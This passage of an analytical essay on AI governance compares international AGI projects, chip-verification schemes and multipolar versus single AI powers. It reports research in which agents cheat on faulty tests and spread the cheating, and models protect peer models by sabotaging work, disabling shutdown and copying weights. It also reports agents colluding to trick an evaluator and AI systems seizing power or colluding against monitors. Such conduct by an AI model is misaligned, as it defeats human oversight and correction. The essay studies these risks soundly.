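By the four tests for a single agency, the project looks much more like one agency than the court that Ash and Birch share does. It would have final authority over advanced AI and could shut out rivals. Customers could not switch to a member that trained its own frontier models, because no member could train them. The project would resemble a federation only in dividing computing power and model weights among governments that still have their own police and armies.

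The project's treatment of outsiders also resembles that of Nozick's dominant association, which had to compensate the hermit. The project would forbid risky training runs, at least in its members' territory, and the proposal includes benefits for non-member countries that cooperate. An Indian company that gave up training its own models would presumably expect cheap access to the project's models.

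Forethought mainly wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to limit the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. These aims conflict because the better the project is at preventing rivals, the more depends on its internal safeguards. If those failed, nobody outside the project would be strong enough to intervene.

The history of Intelsat supports part of the plan, because it showed that countries could jointly build an important technology even though one of them had most of the expertise. But Intelsat never covered the whole world, because the Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. China would be outside a project founded by democracies, and would have much the same reason to build its own as the Soviet Union had. If it did, there would be a federation on one side of a border and China on the other, which Nozick's account allows.

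The United States had led the founding of Intelsat, but it also weakened the organisation by opening it to competition. Intelsat's members had promised to consult it before they set up separate international systems. In 1984 Ronald Reagan decided that such systems were in the American national interest, and an American company launched a competing satellite in 1988. An American president who thought the partners in an AI project were slowing it down could do the same, and the partners would have few ways to object.

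Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting one or more companies build AGI while investors from many countries buy their shares. Governments would set rules for responsible development, and the companies would strengthen their own governance. Bostrom considers this more practical than a joint project modeled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is only a few years away.

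Shares would give other countries a reason to tolerate the leader. In the game of racing and pausing, two states found it easier to pause when the loser still got something, as a Chinese pension fund would if it owned 5 per cent of the winning company. But shareholders, like the court, have no guards to enforce their claims. If the home government seized the company or stopped it from paying foreign shareholders, they would have to sue in that government's courts. Bostrom's plan aims to make such a seizure less likely but can't rule it out. The plan would share the gains from a dominant developer without preventing its dominance.

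### How could members check one another?

A federation of governments would need to know what its members were doing with their chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. But satellite images give only a rough idea of how many chips a data centre holds, as with Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips, but they would still not know whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, since the same chips can do both.

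Yonadav Shavit (2023) suggested a way to check how developers train their AI models in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would pick some chips at random and check that their fingerprints matched the records. They could also repeat short stretches of training to make sure the records were genuine.

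Random checks work well on chips that the inspectors know about. If 1 per cent of a country's declared chips are in breach of the rules and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they miss every such chip is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. This holds whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

But the inspectors learn nothing about chips that a country hasn't declared, so Shavit's plan also requires governments to track chips from the factory. This is feasible for new chips because few factories can make them. Chips sold before tracking began are a problem, and so is progress in software. If the computing needed for a given model halves every six months, as Sytsma's estimate of software progress implies, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 1,600 in three years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building.

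Much of the verification equipment is also unproven. A government would have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the chips, and the rival would have to trust that inspectors were not stealing its models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a separate project to develop ways of verifying international agreements, including mechanisms built into the hardware, which suggests that reliable tools do not yet exist.

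Verification also depends on cryptography, because a chip has to sign its records so that nobody can forge them. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms in which they found weaknesses. If a chip used one of those algorithms, its owner might be able to fake its records. Designers can use the newer standards, which the findings do not affect, but chips already in data centres may be hard to change.

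Some promises can't be checked by inspecting chips. An inspector could visit a command centre and watch an officer approve each strike, but the army could switch the software to automatic the next morning. The promise that Trump and Xi made about military AI therefore depends mostly on trust, or on insiders willing to report a breach. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for such people, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

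Even full cooperation may leave a lot of doubt about compliance. If a treaty had forbidden AI progress at more than double its old speed, METR could not have said for certain whether Anthropic was breaking it, even after months inside the company. A rule would have to limit something easier to measure, such as the number of chips in a training run, although that is only loosely related to the danger.

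Governments could start by testing verification tools before anything important depends on them. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear explosions. They signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974 but could not agree on how to measure them. In 1988, each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The treaty took effect in 1990. An American and a Chinese laboratory could try something similar now by letting each other inspect an old model's training run that contains no secrets worth stealing.

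## Would several AI powers be safer than one?

Territorial division and federation would both leave several AI powers. People might control these powers; for example, the governments in Washington and Beijing might each command their own AI. Or the AI systems might hold the power themselves and pursue their own goals, whatever their makers intended. Rival governments are dangerous mainly because of what their leaders want and fear. With rival AI systems, it is also unclear whether any would care what happens to people.

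### One chance in ten

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that plan, seek power and can improve themselves. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity's values, then a single system that defeats all the others has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a large number survive instead, about a tenth of them will be.

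Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably do better with a large population of AI systems, because some of the systems would advocate for them. Even if few systems were aligned, people might have some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But the systems might fight one another for a long time and kill people they weren't targeting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powers are safer than one, as long as lasting conflict is unlikely.

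If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n systems is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is not is 1 − 0.1ⁿ.

| Number of systems | At least one aligned | At least one not aligned | Most of them aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 99.999% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

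Suppose each AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, independently of the others. If one aligned system can protect everyone, for example by blocking any attack on people, going from one system to twenty raises humanity's chances of being safe from 10 to 88 per cent. But if one misaligned system can ruin everything, for example by releasing a virus that nobody can stop, people are safe only if every system is aligned. Going from one system to five then cuts their chances from 10 to 0.001 per cent. This problem remains even if each system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, because the chance that twenty systems are all aligned is only 12 per cent.

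The truth is probably between these extremes, with people safe if a large enough share of the systems is aligned. Among a thousand independent systems, the aligned share will be very close to a tenth. People are almost certainly safe if a twentieth is enough to protect them, and almost certainly unsafe if it takes a fifth. Having many systems therefore makes the outcome, good or bad, nearly certain.

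The share needed depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use computer security to explain why attackers may have the advantage at first. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. There is only a 1 per cent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker will use. Defence becomes reliable only when the defender can find nearly all the flaws.

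### Would a second system survive?

The first powerful system might disable the others before they could protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to want to, since a rival could later interfere with its plans. Let A be the time it needs to prepare an attack, D the time a follower needs to prepare a defence, and L the follower's lag. An attack succeeds if

A < L + D

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A follower that is 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 18 and survives, but one that is 60 days behind isn't ready until day 63. If an American system of this kind appeared five months before a Chinese one, the Chinese system would survive only if the American attack took more than five months to prepare.

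The inequality may understate the follower's difficulty. It assumes that any finished defence is good enough, but a leader five months ahead could be far stronger if progress is fast.

The leader might also decide not to attack. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, peace 40, and a failed attack 30. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 14 per cent. If a failed attack would instead be worth −100 because of heavy retaliation, the chance has to be above 70 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance would still attack a single rival. But if it had five rivals and an independent 80 per cent chance against each, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of beating them all, so it would keep the peace.

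Having more rivals therefore makes a single winner less likely, if the leader must defeat all of them. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that encouraging more projects may not make people safer overall. With more developers, it is harder to agree not to build such systems and harder to detect and disable a dangerous one.

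### Twenty systems, or the same system twenty times

Developers learn from the same research, train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, so their systems may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that all twenty systems turn out the same way, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that at least one is aligned falls from 88 to 49 per cent, but the chance that all are aligned rises from almost nothing to 5 per cent. Similarity therefore hurts people if they need only one aligned system, but helps them if they need every system to be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note a related trade-off: a single alignment method is less likely to work on very different systems.

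Today's models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warns that models may share blind spots just as people start relying on them to check one another.

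Counting companies can overstate how diverse AI systems are, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of AI forecasters. By the standard formula for averaging, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and twenty to only about 1.3. However, these factual errors are only indirect evidence about the models' values, since two models can get the same date wrong and still treat people very differently.

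*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides more direct evidence of how AI agents behave. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents using one OpenAI model cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheating cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

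But the effect of seeing an accepted cheat varied by developer. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference supports having more than one developer, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

Systems that start out independent may not stay that way. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings, which kept cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, rather than the 30 per cent reached without them. Although an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

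All these agents worked on small tasks with a broken test, and those in the networks all followed the rule on the next problem. These results are far from showing that AI powers would corrupt one another. But testing each system separately could clearly miss how it behaves among others.

### Checks, second chances and somewhere else to go

The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people worry a lot about having many AI powers but too little about having only one. A single organisation could fix its own values permanently, and its top jobs would attract ruthless people. One accident or theft could compromise everything. Fewer outsiders would test its AI, so a deceptive system might fool the organisation more easily. The essay also lists risks of having several powers, including the spread of dangerous weapons and constant attempts at takeover, and it does not claim that several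 would definitely be safer.

Having rival systems also lets developers correct mistakes. If the first advanced system turns out badly, they can learn from it and build a better second one, as they have with past technologies. This works only if the first system can't prevent the second, which again depends on whether defence can keep up with attack.

Supporters of having several AI powers also point out that societies with many centres of power have generally been freer and more resilient than dictatorships. This history is good evidence about how people behave when nobody can stop them, but it is less useful for judging a technology that might let a small group kill millions. Few people would want more countries to have biological weapons, for example, even if that spread power more widely.

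Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and wanted the United States to develop it first. Rendall and colleagues agree that the fear is reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that merging the West's projects would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but describes this conclusion as very uncertain. It favors improving whichever arrangement comes about over pushing for a single project.

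The benefit of having several human-controlled powers is easy to overstate. Suppose each power has an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship. With one power, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone lives under a dictator. With four equally large powers, the chance that everyone does falls to 0.16 per cent, but the chance that at least one power becomes a dictatorship rises to 59 per cent. The expected share of humanity living under a dictator is 20 per cent in both cases.

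Several powers would reduce that average only if the free powers could help people living under the rest, by taking them in, putting pressure on their rulers or showing them a better way to live. Leaving can cost more than it saves, as it would have for Tom, whose move would have cost 600, and a government can refuse to let people go. But if people are willing to give up a lot to avoid a world with no free country, four powers are much better than one.

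### What rivals can do to everyone else

Rivalry can lead to a race or a war that neither side wants, as in the moratorium game that Roussel and colleagues studied. But people outside the leading powers, and ordinary people inside them, could also suffer if the powers got along well.

Two AI powers might agree to keep the most capable models and chips away from everyone else. This could prevent biological attacks, but it could also leave India or Brazil permanently dependent on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly reduced the danger of nuclear war while preserving the superpowers' advantage. Two powers can make such a deal more easily than ten, and a group of ten is more likely to include one that will sell a dangerous system to anyone who pays.

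Each power could still dominate the people in its own territory. Rulers have usually needed taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers, and competition with other states gave them a reason not to drive these people away. If AI does the work and the policing, a ruler can lose a million citizens without becoming weaker. The benefit of rival states may therefore be weakest when AI is most advanced. Rulers could also cooperate against their own people, for example by returning one another's dissidents.

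If the AI systems hold the power themselves, competition could also shrink the aligned systems' share of it. Suppose two systems start out equal. One doubles its resources every year, and the other grows by 90 per cent a year because it spends some of its resources on helping people. After 50 years, the second system has about 7 per cent of their combined resources. It could avoid this by growing as fast as its rival and helping people later, but those people would have to survive until then, and the system would have to keep its values in the meantime.

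Misaligned systems could also combine against the aligned ones. If 18 of 20 equal systems are misaligned, they could take the tenth of all resources that the other two hold. They would gain from this if they lost 5 per cent of all resources in the fight, but not if they lost 15 per cent. With strong enough defences, a minority of aligned systems could keep its share, which might be plenty for humanity.

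### Could AI systems keep their promises?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AI systems they discuss will not bargain, because of the hidden information and commitment problems that Fearon described. Any concession by the weaker system strengthens the other, so conceding may only hasten the attack.

But some AI systems might be better placed than states to keep agreements. They need not retire or die, so they could care a lot about the distant future. If an AI system gives next year a weight of 0.99, instead of Birch's 0.9, permanent peace is worth 99 times as much to it as one year's peace, so obeying almost any court could be worthwhile. With a 10 per cent chance each year that one side becomes dominant, that multiple falls to about 8, compared with 4.3 for Birch's weight at the same risk. Patience therefore helps much less when the balance of power is unstable.

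AI systems might also be able to read one another's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies simple programs that do this before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

One of the programs, DupocBot, defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues had shown in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about what the other will do. A program that defects against DupocBot gets 0 instead of 3, because DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even if the programs play only once.

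Duclaux and colleagues then limited the information that programs had about one another. They measured transparency from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent exactly. In one set of simulations, each program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. Mutual defection was the only stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required certainty about their opponent needed full transparency to cooperate.

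The exact threshold is tentative because there were only eight programs and some of the outcomes depend on an unsolved problem in logic. If Duclaux and colleagues assumed the wrong answer to that problem, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Even so, a small improvement in inspection could sometimes move two AI powers suddenly from hostility to cooperation.

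Reading an opponent's code is harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing code was so fragile that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models are better at it. The best model tested in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds, and today's models would probably do better.

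Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs to play against one another, with each agent able to read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own score displaced both. Letting agents read each other's code doesn't seem to be enough to guarantee good behaviour.

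A modern AI model consists of billions of learned numbers, not a short program, and nobody can yet reliably read its intentions from those numbers. An honest system could also install a different version of itself the day after an inspection, so inspections would have to continue.

A government can use AI to make its own promises believable only to the extent that people hand the decision over to the AI. Suppose China inspects an American system and finds that it will never launch a first strike. China still learns little about what the United States will do if the American president can overrule or replace the system. To make the promise believable, the United States would have to remove that power, and so give up control over part of its defence.

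### Agreements against people

AI systems that can make agreements with one another can also make them at people's expense, which is the main reason Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cooperation. When a developer uses AI systems to report each other's misconduct, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma means that neither reports the other. The transparency that would help AI powers keep the peace would then help them deceive the people relying on them to check one another.

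Some models already protect other models without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from American and Chinese developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers told each model only about its past interactions with another model. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model, for example by introducing errors into their work, disabling shutdown processes or copying the other model's weights. The behaviour was stronger if the other model had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99 per cent, but it also occurred when it had not been.

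Duclaux and colleagues also cite reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, as part of a joint effort to trick the evaluator.

This evidence weakens the argument that several AI systems would automatically keep one another honest, but it doesn't show that AI powers would form a lasting alliance. A model that helps another in one test isn't giving up territory or resources to it, and OpenAI's agents shared a goal that rival powers might not have. People would need to test specifically whether AI systems keep one another honest, preferably with models from different developers and in situations where a model gains more by reporting honestly than by protecting its peer.

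### Federation or merger?

Suppose two AI systems hold 60 and 40 per cent of the world's power and can inspect each other well. They could form a federation like that of Ash and Birch and keep watching each other, or they could design a new system together that gives 60 per cent weight to the first system's goals and 40 per cent to the second's. Each would then check the design, hand over its resources and shut down.

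A merger solves the commitment problem more completely than a federation does. In a federation, the stronger system might grow to 80 per cent and demand new terms, but after a merger neither system remains to make demands. A federation also needs new inspections whenever a member improves itself, which could be every few days if progress is fast, whereas a merger needs one very thorough inspection.

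However, a merger is permanent, so if one side has hidden a preference for its own goals in the new system, the other can't get its resources back. A federation is less risky because its members keep their own forces. The two systems would therefore probably federate if they could detect preparations for an attack but could not fully verify a common successor. If they could also verify the successor, they would have a strong reason to merge, especially if the balance of power between them was shifting. AI systems that are better at keeping agreements may therefore be less likely to remain separate powers.

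Very strong defences would reduce the pressure on two AI systems to merge, because each would have less to fear from the other's growth. They might also prefer to divide territory if their goals didn't conflict much, or if a compromise would be worth little to either.

How people fared after the merger would depend largely on whether an aligned system had taken part and how strong its position was. If an aligned system held a tenth of the power and bargained well, the merged system might give human interests about a tenth of the weight, which could be enough for people to live very comfortably. If no aligned system took part, the merged system might give human interests no weight, and people would have no rival system to turn to.
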